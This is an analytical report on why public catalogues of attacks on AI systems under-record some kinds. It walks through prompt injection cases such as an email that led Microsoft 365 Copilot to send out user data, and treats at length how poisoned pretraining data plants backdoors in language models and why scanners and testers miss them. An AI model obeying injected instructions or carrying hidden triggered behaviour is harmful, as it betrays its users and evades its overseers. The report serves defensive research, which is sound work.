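# Selection effects and detection bias in the public record of attacks on AI systems

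## What the public record of attacks on AI systems contains

The public record of attacks on AI systems consists of openly available catalogues, databases and reports that describe attacks on software built on machine learning. Security teams, regulators and military planners use it to learn which attacks occur and decide which to test their own systems against. An attack enters the record only if someone notices it, recognises it as an attack and makes it public, and the people compiling a source accept it. Some kinds of attack are far more likely than others to meet these conditions. A selection effect is a systematic difference between the cases in a collection and the cases outside it. Detection bias is a selection effect that arises because some cases are easier to notice than others.

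The public record contains both incidents and exercises. An incident is an attack that a real adversary carried out against a system in use. An exercise is an attack that researchers or a red team (people employed to test a system by attacking it) carried out to show that the attack works. The distinction matters because researchers don't have to detect an attack they staged themselves.

### Kinds of attack

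Writers on AI security sort attacks into a few classes. The American non-profit MITRE launched a catalogue of attacks, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), in 2021. The catalogue's data file includes cases of each class (MITRE, 2026).

Evasion means altering an input so that a running model misreads it. Two people in China used it against the Shanghai tax office's facial recognition service. They bought identity details and face photographs on a black market, used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and fed the videos to the identity check through a virtual camera app. They used the resulting access to send invoices from a shell company and collected $77 million.

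Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the model misbehaves. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which launched on Twitter in March 2016, learned from its conversations. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to feed it abuse. Tay began to produce abuse too, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Attackers can plant one by poisoning training data, but there are other ways. In one exercise, researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered the template that comes packaged with a model and formats each conversation, without changing the model's weights. When a chosen word or topic came up, and only then, the template added the researchers' instructions to the text the model read. The method worked on eighteen models.

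Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by querying it many times and training on the answers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had sent about 16 million queries to its model Claude through about 24,000 accounts and used the output to train their own models.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could do this to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending the user an email. When Copilot retrieved the email as background for a later request, it followed the instructions inside, searched the user's data and sent what it found to an outside address. The user did not have to open the email. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited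 it.

### The catalogues

ATLAS is small and focuses more on attacks than the large general databases do, but published counts of its case studies disagree. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 in a table of incident databases with entry counts as of July 2026. That figure is probably more than a year old, because Trend Micro, a security vendor, gave the same number when it announced that MITRE had accepted its case, which MITRE added in April 2025. EC-Council, a training body, counts 57 "real-world case studies", which was correct between the end of March and the end of June 2026. MITRE's data file for July 2026 has 68.

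MITRE labels 18 of its 68 cases as incidents and the other 50 as exercises, so calling the whole collection "real-world" overstates it. In one of the 18 incidents, the listed "actor" is a team of security researchers who found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had left its source code open to anyone who registered an account. No adversary took part, so a strict definition would reduce the count to 17. Another incident describes a deepfake tool on sale to criminals and how a buyer could use it, but no particular victim. Conversely, MITRE labels one case an exercise even though it involved real users. A researcher uploaded a booby-trapped add-on for the AI assistant ClawdBot to a public registry, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. He used the access only to warn them.

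Judged by their descriptions, four of the 18 incidents involve evasion, two poisoning, two prompt injection and one model extraction. In most of the other nine, the attackers relied on conventional means, such as stolen cloud credentials, malware inside a model file or an unprotected server, or they used an AI service as a tool for attacking something else. One of the nine, by a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, combined stolen credentials with tools for bypassing a model's safeguards, and another reader might reasonably class it as prompt injection. None of the 18 involves a backdoor in a model. Both prompt injections failed. The instructions that Check Point found in a malware sample had no effect on the models it tested them on, and a syntax error disabled the destructive prompt that an intruder had added to Amazon's coding assistant. About half of the 50 exercises rely on prompt injection,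 and in those it generally works. A ranking of techniques based on all 68 cases would therefore largely reflect what researchers chose to try.

None of the 68 cases involves an attack on a military AI system, which leaves a gap for defence planners. The closest is a campaign by Russian state-backed hackers against Ukraine's security and defence sector, in which the hackers themselves used a language model to write commands for their malware.

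The other large databases have much wider aims. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit, covers all kinds of AI harm, from fatal car crashes to biased algorithms. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84 per cent. Most of these contributors send in news articles they have read rather than searching for cases, and human editors then decide whether each article describes a discrete event.

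The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor without volunteers. Language models sort clusters of news articles from a commercial platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant material. The software groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or a long feature that appears months after an event can create a new entry. This inflates the totals a good deal. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

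AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, draws on research papers and media reports and links its entries to CVE, the standard register of software flaws. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues compiled a collection of 32 cases. It is the only collection in Bieringer and colleagues' table based on anonymous reports, so it gives a rare view of events that the organisations concerned had not disclosed to the press.

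| Record | Entries, July 2026 | What an entry describes | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 68 | An attack: 18 incidents, 50 exercises | Security companies, AI developers, researchers, MITRE's partner firms |
| AI Incident Database | more than 1,500 | A harm or near harm involving AI, with or without an attacker | Volunteers, mostly passing on news articles |
| OECD monitor | more than 16,600 | An AI incident or hazard, with or without an attacker | News articles that language models sort |
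| AVID | more than 1,500 | A vulnerability or failure, security-related or ethical | Research papers and media |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Mainly a security incident | Anonymous reports |

The sizes of the last four come from Bieringer and colleagues. These sizes can't be used to estimate the number of attacks, because nobody has separated the attacks in the thousands of news-based entries from the accidents, misuses and scandals. Bieringer and colleagues point out that an unethical use of AI differs from a security incident because it has no attacker.

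### How a case gets into ATLAS

ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations published in 2020. The matrix had a *Case Studies Page* with explicit selection criteria. Its compilers wanted a range of attacks (evasion, poisoning, model replication, ordinary software flaws), attackers (from average users to a fully equipped red team), technical settings, and uses both inside and outside security. They called the cases "real world attacks on production ML systems". Of the seven cases on the page, five are the work of outside researchers or of companies testing their own systems. The sixth is the Clearview discovery, which the compilers say involved no adversarial machine learning. The seventh, Tay, involved people who meant harm.

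That was a sensible way to choose, because a team that wants to show engineers the breadth of a new threat should pick one good case of each kind. But the team's plan determines the proportions in such a collection, so an equal number of poisoning and evasion cases doesn't show that attackers use the two equally often.

ATLAS opened in June 2021 with 13 case studies, according to MITRE's release notes (2021), and had 33 by September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Ten months later it had 68. Changes in how cases were collected explain this doubling at least as well as a rise in attacks would. In September 2024, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a research centre with corporate members, launched a website for sharing AI incidents and published new case studies that it said were based on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises. Cunningham and Dotter (2026),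 in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the centre's Secure AI project with more than 20 further case studies, a simpler submission procedure and a switch to monthly releases. They thank 16 contributing companies, including CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Booz Allen Hamilton. Of the 35 cases added after September 2025, 27 are exercises.

Some of the additions were also old. In December 2022, Norton's researchers found phishing pages in a commercial detector's logs with brand logos altered to fool an image classifier. MITRE added the case to ATLAS in September 2025. A chart of ATLAS cases by date of entry would therefore reflect the compilers' activity more than the attackers'.

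MITRE's data file names a reporter for 17 of the 18 incidents. Eight came from security companies such as McAfee, Sysdig and Check Point, whose business is finding attacks on other people's systems. Six came from the organisation that made or ran the system under attack: Microsoft twice, and PyTorch, ID.me, Amazon and Anthropic once each. Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, reported the Shanghai case, Microsoft's incident response team reported one it found while investigating a break-in, and Ukraine's computer emergency team, the only government body, reported one. There is no obvious way for an attack to enter the file if no security company watches the system and its owner prefers not to disclose it. The exercises are also concentrated, with one security blog, Embrace the Red, accounting for five of the 50, more than the total number of evasion incidents.

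MITRE lists the actor as unknown in nine of the 18 incidents, so an incident can be included without attribution, the identification of who carried out the attack.

### Technique maturity

Besides case studies, ATLAS lists techniques, the individual steps an attacker can take. Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique a maturity label that describes the evidence for it. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is "Demonstrated" if it has been effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. It is "Realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

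The labels rank techniques by the public evidence of their use, though their order may lead planners to read them as a scale of danger. One documented incident is enough to give a technique the top label, but undocumented use does not change its label, however common that use is. For example, ATLAS includes, as a preparatory step, reading journals and conference papers to learn how a target's models work, and MITRE labels it only "Feasible". Real attackers have almost certainly done this, but reading leaves no trace for a victim to find, so no incident report mentions it. Other hostile acts that leave little trace could likewise have the same label as a technique that nobody uses.

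### The harm requirement

Definitions also exclude cases. Bieringer and colleagues consulted practitioners from industry, government, research and non-profits about what an AI security incident report should contain, and ETSI, a European standards body, has used their scheme as the basis for a reporting standard. Under their definition, an incident must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and that effect must lead to at least one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.

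A dormant backdoor meets only the first part of the definition. The attacker has already compromised the model's integrity, but the model works normally and harms no one until someone presents the trigger. The definition treats some other attacks unevenly. Model extraction can qualify under the intellectual property clause, even though the victim's model keeps working as before. ATLAS lists the malicious prompt in Amazon's coding assistant as an incident, but Amazon said it affected no services or customers, so it would probably not meet a harm requirement.

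The requirement is reasonable because it follows the OECD's definition, suits laws that oblige companies to report serious incidents, and keeps a register from filling up with trivial probes. Bieringer and colleagues also provide a separate form for vulnerabilities, which could record a backdoor that someone has found but nobody has triggered. Other compilers are less strict. The AIID accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", and the OECD has a category for hazards. A quiet attack can therefore still be recorded, but it may well be filed separately from incidents, and a planner who counts only incidents will miss it. Even the looser rules cannot capture a backdoor that nobody has found.

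### From attack to entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six stages that an AI harm must pass through to enter a public incident database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must be made and survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions (its scope). They were considering AI harms in general, most of them accidents. For attacks, the six stages can be grouped into four filters.

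| Stage in Mengesha and colleagues | Filter | What has to happen to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detection | Someone notices that something is wrong |
| Attribution | Recognition | Someone judges that an attacker caused it, and not error or chance |
| Recording | Disclosure | Logs or other evidence exist and survive |
| Disclosure and reporting | Disclosure | Someone who knows chooses to make it public |
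| Capture | Capture | A compiler comes across the case |
| Within scope | Capture | The case meets the compiler's definition |

The second row obscures an extra judgement that attacks require. Mengesha and colleagues use "attribution" for the judgement that an AI system was at fault. For an attack, the cause of the fault must also be established, because a model that misreads an image may have met a hostile input or made an ordinary mistake. The table also simplifies the role of recording, since an operator without logs will struggle to recognise an attack, let alone disclose it.

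Exercises bypass the first half of the route. The people who carry one out know that it happened and that it was an attack, and they usually did it in order to publish. The only step left is for the compiler to include it. This explains much of why exercises outnumber incidents in ATLAS by almost three to one, and it means that the catalogue's exercises and incidents are samples of different populations.

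Mengesha and colleagues also outline which events are likely to reach the public record. The most likely are sudden, dramatic, clearly caused by an AI system, and harmful to English-speaking consumers who complain. Tay fits this description almost perfectly. Events that leave a record but face some obstacle to becoming public are less likely to appear. These include terrorism-related incidents that authorities suppress for national security reasons, and an attack on a military system would presumably face the same obstacle. The least likely are slow, subtle and diffuse harms with no institutional record. They concede that their method has particular trouble with deliberate attacks, since attackers "declare nothing" and failed attacks go unreported.

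They add that the biases at the different stages compound multiplicatively, and a little arithmetic shows why this matters. Write π for the inclusion probability, the chance that an attack of a given kind ends up in the public record. It is the product of the chances of passing each filter, given that the attack has passed the ones before:

π = p(detection) × p(recognition) × p(disclosure) × p(capture)

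Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attacks of one kind get through each filter, so π is one in sixteen. A second kind differs only in that victims detect one in twenty, so its π is one in 160. If both kinds occur equally often, the first will appear in the catalogues ten times as often as the second.

The number of recorded attacks of a given kind is, on average, N × π, where N is the number that took place and π is the probability that each was recorded. ATLAS has no incident involving a backdoored model. This could be because π is close to zero for backdoors, since they are built to stay hidden and some definitions exclude them until they are triggered. It could equally be because N is close to zero. Planting a backdoor takes access and patience, and attackers may not bother if easier methods work. The incidents in ATLAS include attackers who succeeded with stolen passwords, a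 wig or a virtual camera app. The two explanations call for different test plans, and the catalogues alone are not enough to tell which is right. A planner choosing which attacks to try on a system before deployment needs to know which kinds go unrecorded, and whether enough are missing to change the choice.

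## How poisoned data and backdoors come to be noticed or missed

A poisoning attack on a language model involves several organisations, none of which sees all of it. The attacker plants text where a developer will later collect it. The developer trains a model on that text and its other data, tests the model and releases it. If the attack has installed a backdoor, the person who triggers it may work in a third organisation.

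| Step | Trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting text on websites | Public posts or pages | Site owners, moderators, readers |
| Collecting web pages | Copies in an archive | The archive's operator and anyone who downloads it |
| Screening the text | A few bad documents among millions of good ones | The developer's data team |
| Training | Slightly different weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) | The developer |
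| Testing | None, unless a test happens to contain the trigger | The developer, outside testers |
| Release | The weights, if the developer publishes them | Anyone who downloads the model |
| Use | A harmful answer or action when the trigger appears | The user, and the operator if it keeps logs |

### From web page to training data

Language models first learn from a vast body of text, most of it from the web, in a stage known as pre-training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in that text. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid tampering with live sites, they swapped real comments in the archived pages for their own and ran the pages through the software behind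 Dolma 3, an open training set. The conversion to plain text preserved 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then survived the screening for length, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives the share of all pages through which a planted comment could reach the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about one page in 750. As the next experiment shows, 250 documents can be enough to install a simple backdoor. To get that many through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages and post a little over 6,000 comments, some 96 per cent of which would never reach a training set. The attack would therefore leave a fairly large public trace. But the screening software looks for poor text, and hostile text can be well written. Graf and colleagues found that planted comments fared about as well as natural ones. A moderator who came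 across a few of them would probably take them for spam, in which case the attack would have been detected but not recognised as an attack.

Attackers can't see much either. Site owners decide who may post, archive operators decide which pages to copy, developers decide what to keep, and none of them tells the attacker what they decided. Graf and colleagues also tried putting text on other people's pages through online advertisements, and found that it never reaches the training data because the extraction software doesn't pick it up. An attacker who used advertisements would fail and might never find out. With so little feedback and a long wait for any result, many attackers may not think poisoning is worth trying.

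### How little poison is enough

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

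For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If all documents were of similar length, a reviewer reading at random would find about one poisoned document in every 620,000. A software filter for gibberish would probably catch these particular documents, which mixed ordinary prose with random characters and words. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

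A search of the training data can fail even when the searcher knows what to look for. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made language models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training text. They did this by using an optimisation method to craft other text, which took up less than 0.005 per cent of the training data. The models did no worse on standard benchmarks. The method had a benign purpose. A data owner could use it to prove that someone had trained a model on their data, with a chance of error below 1 in 10⁵⁵. The owner knows the prompt and can check for the secret in moments, while the developer has all the data and the whole model but doesn't know there is a secret to check for.

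### Whether the backdoor reaches the finished model

After pre-training, developers train a model further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks with checkable solutions. This later training could remove a backdoor before anyone noticed it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, followed a backdoor through the whole process. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

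Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was an odd string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own computers would supply during ordinary work. In the largest model, the file-path trigger produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests, and the success rate for a single attempt was 50.9 per cent. The odd string did much worse, at 10.5 per cent over 32 attempts and 1.8 per cent for one. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt rate because an attacker needs only one success over many uses. The single-attempt rate is more useful for judging whether a tester would notice the backdoor, since a tester may run each test only once.

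Without the trigger, the poisoned models showed almost no sign of the backdoor. They produced the command in 0.0 per cent of responses to a standard set of requests, and in at most 0.06 per cent of responses to requests that resembled the triggered ones. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean one. The poisoned documents were also hard to spot, because they stated the rule in ordinary prose styled as technical notes and forum answers, with no fixed format.

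The 0.1 per cent dose is about 500,000 documents, though, so an attacker would leave a far larger trace than in Souly and colleagues' experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 documents, using the odd string, the backdoor still worked on 1.4 per cent of requests over 32 attempts, but that figure comes from a single training run.

Other experiments suggest that backdoors are less durable. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor installed during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) worked more than 90 per cent of the time, but a later round of clean preference training deactivated it. Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models: a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect and one with 709 million kept under 15. Hu and colleagues found the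 reverse, with larger models more vulnerable. The most likely explanation is that Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger. It made the model generally favour one company over another, so clean training could reduce the bias directly, whereas a backdoor stays inactive while the model trains on clean examples. This does not explain why preference training deactivated the backdoor in the first study, so durability must also depend on how and when the attacker plants it.

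If routine training removes some backdoors, some poisoning attacks fail without anyone knowing they took place. These failed attacks would be missing from the public record, as are successful attacks that no one has discovered.

### Finding a trigger by chance

Suppose a tester tries inputs at random, and each has a probability q of containing the trigger. One test misses it with probability 1 − q, and N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of hitting the trigger at least once is therefore

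1 − (1 − q)^N

| Probability that one test hits the trigger | 10,000 tests | 1 million tests | 1 billion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

With q at one in a million, even a serious effort of 10,000 tests would almost certainly find nothing. It takes about three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering the backdoor at least once. The last column is closer to the number of requests a popular service might handle than to the size of any test programme. A backdoor with a one-in-a-million trigger would probably activate about a thousand times in a billion requests, so the public would encounter it long before most testers did. But the formula covers only activations. Someone still has to notice one and question it, and a user who gets a strange answer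 may simply ask again.

The formula also holds only if the trigger always works. If it works half the time, as the file-path trigger does on a single attempt, the effective q is half as large, and the probability that a million tests find it is about 40 per cent instead of 63. For the odd string, which works 1.8 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

The value of q depends as much on where the test inputs come from as on the trigger. If the trigger is a file path containing a company's name, q is close to zero on general test questions but could be high on the company's own machines. Testers who don't use inputs from the system's intended setting could run millions of tests and learn very little about such a trigger. For arbitrary strings, length matters most. The models in Hu and colleagues' experiment had a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, so a tester could try every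 one-token trigger in a day or so, but there are 23 billion possible two-token triggers.

Some backdoors are easier to find than this suggests, because inputs other than the exact trigger also set them off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words drew harmful responses from backdoored models, as the planted words did. If such variants raised q from one in a million to one in 10,000, the chance of finding the backdoor in 10,000 tests would rise from 1 per cent to 63 per cent. However, when Souly and colleagues tried strings that resembled their triggers, these seldom worked.

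### What scanners can find

A tester who has a model's weights can search them for a backdoor instead of hoping to come across it by chance. In 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor in a language model. The first is that a trigger captures the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which words most affect the next one, so the rest of the prompt hardly matters and the output becomes much more predictable. The second is that backdoored models tend to repeat pieces of the data that poisoned them, sometimes including the trigger, when prompted with the special markers that structure a conversation. The third is that part of a trigger can also work, and in some models a single token of the original phrase is enough. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft tested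 it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms.

The scanner needs the weights, so it can't check a model that a company offers only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft had more difficulty with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. Hu and colleagues are particularly worried about behaviour of this kind, such as a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits.

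The scanner may also struggle when the trigger isn't a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the idea that models leak their poisoned training data, not the rest of Microsoft's procedure, but it suggests that subtle triggers leak much less than fixed phrases.

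Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models to compare methods of finding triggers. They assumed that the defender had the weights and knew what the attacker wanted the model to do. A standard method, which searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, never recovered the planted trigger but kept finding other text that worked. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusals recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time. They found it much easier to tell that something was odd about a model than to identify what was odd.

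Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports a similar pattern. His scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label did not distinguish the fifth backdoored model from the clean ones. The scanner labelled no clean model "backdoored", but with only 17 clean models, the true false-alarm rate for that label could still be as high as 16 per cent. He had also used these models to develop the scanner.

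The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Testers planted backdoors in some models and research teams competed to identify those models, a method that can also help to estimate how many attacks go unrecorded. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives each detector's score as the chance that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The more successful of the two main detection approaches, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, scored 0.91 on image classifiers in 2020 and 1.00 on language models in April 2024, but only 0.71 in a round on computer-network data.

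The perfect scores depended on triggers that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When testers gave the four leading detectors a set that included language models with less reliable triggers, scores varied widely and at worst fell to about the level of guessing. There were only 12 of these models, and in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers made little difference. Still, an attacker who needs only occasional success could choose a less reliable trigger, which might also make the backdoor harder to find.

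Detectors can also raise false alarms on clean models. These models often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and the shortcuts can behave much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans. Because of them, a tester who finds an input that reliably misleads a model can't easily tell whether anyone planted the weakness.

False alarms are a bigger problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. In a scan of 100,000 models, it would find eight of the ten backdoors and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Someone would have to investigate every flagged model without a victim or visible damage to guide them. Even a good scanner might therefore add few confirmed cases to the public record.

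Many users are in a weaker position than any of these testers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that someone who downloads a model from a public site usually can't inspect its training data or compare it with the original weights. They can ask it questions and read its responses, but whether they find a backdoor that way depends on chance.

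### What theory says about detection

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One of their methods adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature makes the model give the output the attacker chose. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input, and modern cryptography relies on the assumption that nobody can do this in a reasonable time.

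That method works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can't look inside the model. Their other method hides it even from a tester who has the full weights and training data, but applies to a narrower family of training algorithms, which use randomly chosen features of the input. The attacker hides the backdoor by tampering with those random choices. In both cases the attacker either trains the model or controls the randomness in its training. The theorem is therefore much more relevant to the threat from dishonest contractors and suppliers than to the threat from a stranger who plants comments on websites.

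Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on what poisoning can hide. Every backdoor has a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. In many poisoning attacks, the model learns this rule only from labels, which show it how to respond to each example. Kaneko argues that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use these labels to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

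The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply them. In practice, these examples come from red teams or investigations after an attack, so the result is more promising for containing a known backdoor than for discovering an unknown one. The result also doesn't cover attacks that pass information to the model by other means. These seem to include the specially crafted text of Bouaziz and colleagues and Hu and colleagues' documents, which state the rule in prose.

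### How real cases came to light

The best-known real case of poisoning, the attack on the chatbot Tay, was noticed without a detector because Tay's abusive output was public from the start. Tay was online for only 16 hours, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). The attackers wanted an audience, but if they had taught the chatbot to misbehave only in response to a rare phrase, the public would have seen far less abuse.

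Malicious files on model-sharing sites are another group of real cases. Some model formats let a file contain program code that runs when a user loads the model. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool called ModelShield that loads each model in isolation, runs it and records what it does to the computer. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between late March and early May 2026. The tool flagged 41, all on Hugging Face, the largest source in the sample. Ali and Case describe two of these as real-world malware. One collected information about the host computer and sent it out. The other gave a remote attacker control of the machine, and had been on the site for three days and downloaded 108 times when they found it.

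Four existing scanners each caught between 29 and 93 per cent of the 41 files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its own checks, caught 56 per cent. These figures are subject to a selection effect because the 41 files are the ones ModelShield caught. ModelShield therefore scores 100 per cent by construction, and nobody knows how many files all five tools missed.

ModelShield flags a model only if it does something harmful to the computer during the test. In these cases, the attackers had hidden conventional malware in a model file. A backdoor in the weights that changed the model's answers would contain no such code, and without its trigger the model would do nothing the tool could record.

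Reese and colleagues mention an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by altering code, according to a Chinese news report that Reuters cited. Few details are public, but the case shows that someone with legitimate access can interfere with training without planting anything on the web, and that outsiders depend on the company or a leak to hear of it.

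Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no hidden triggers were currently being seen in the wild, which fits their absence from the incidents in ATLAS. The TrojAI teams also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This search is better evidence that backdoors are rare than their absence from ATLAS, but it would be stronger if the detectors were reliable on unfamiliar models. Reese and colleagues describe detection in large language models as an unsolved problem, and their programme didn't cover models much above seven billion parameters. The search could easily have missed a careful attacker, though it makes a wave of crude backdoors in public models less likely.

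### Are laboratory backdoors realistic?

Almost everything known about hidden triggers comes from researchers' exercises, and some of those researchers doubt that real attacks would look the same. Hughes and colleagues note that researchers usually install backdoors with a short, inexpensive round of fine-tuning, which tends to damage the model in other ways. In their experiments, scores on a test of truthfulness changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points, and the backdoored models were easier to prompt into breaking their rules even without the trigger. On this view, the experiments exaggerate the danger, because a developer's routine checks might well reject such a model before it reached a product.

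One argument for still using crude backdoors as a minimum test of defences is that a method that can't find them is unlikely to find better ones. This is a good reason to doubt the detectors, but it isn't evidence that anyone is carrying out the attacks.

Hu and colleagues' experiment answers more of the objection. Their attacker could change only the pre-training text, the later training was clean, and the finished models did as well on benchmarks as unpoisoned ones. The experiment was still unrealistic in other ways, because the models were far smaller than commercial ones, the malicious command was always the same, and the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training set. Graf and colleagues studied how poisoned text gets into a training set, but they used simulation and a different kind of poison. Neither team showed that text from live websites could produce a backdoor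 in a commercial model, and it would be hard to test this ethically.

Many attackers may also have little reason to poison web text. Someone who wants to take over the computers of people who download models can already do it with a malicious file, which works at once and requires no training. Poisoning is slower and less certain. It makes more sense for an attacker who can wait, wants lasting access to a particular organisation, and can't get a file or an email past its defences. Few criminals fit that description, but some states do, and they have good reason to choose a trigger that nobody else will come across.

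## How attacks on running systems come to be noticed or missed

Evasion, model extraction and prompt injection target a system that is already running, so attackers can often tell within seconds whether they have succeeded, while poisoners have to wait for someone else to train a model. The victim of an attack on a running system may find out much later or never, depending on what traces the attack leaves and who sees them.

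| Attack | What it leaves behind | Who holds it | When the victim learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input, and a wrong answer that looks like any other mistake | The operator, if it keeps inputs | When the truth arrives by another route, if it ever does |
| Model extraction | Thousands or millions of queries | The model's provider | During the campaign or afterwards, if the provider compares accounts |
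| Prompt injection | Instructions in an email, web page or file | Whoever stores the text | When someone reads the text or traces a strange action back to it |

### Evasion and the tax fraud case

When someone evades a model, the model answers as usual. Nothing crashes, nobody logs in without permission, and the log entry looks the same as one for a correct answer. The operator needs information from another source to find out that the answer was wrong. For example, a bank learns that its fraud model let a bad payment through when a customer complains. Even then, the bank knows only that the model made a mistake and doesn't know whether someone caused it deliberately.

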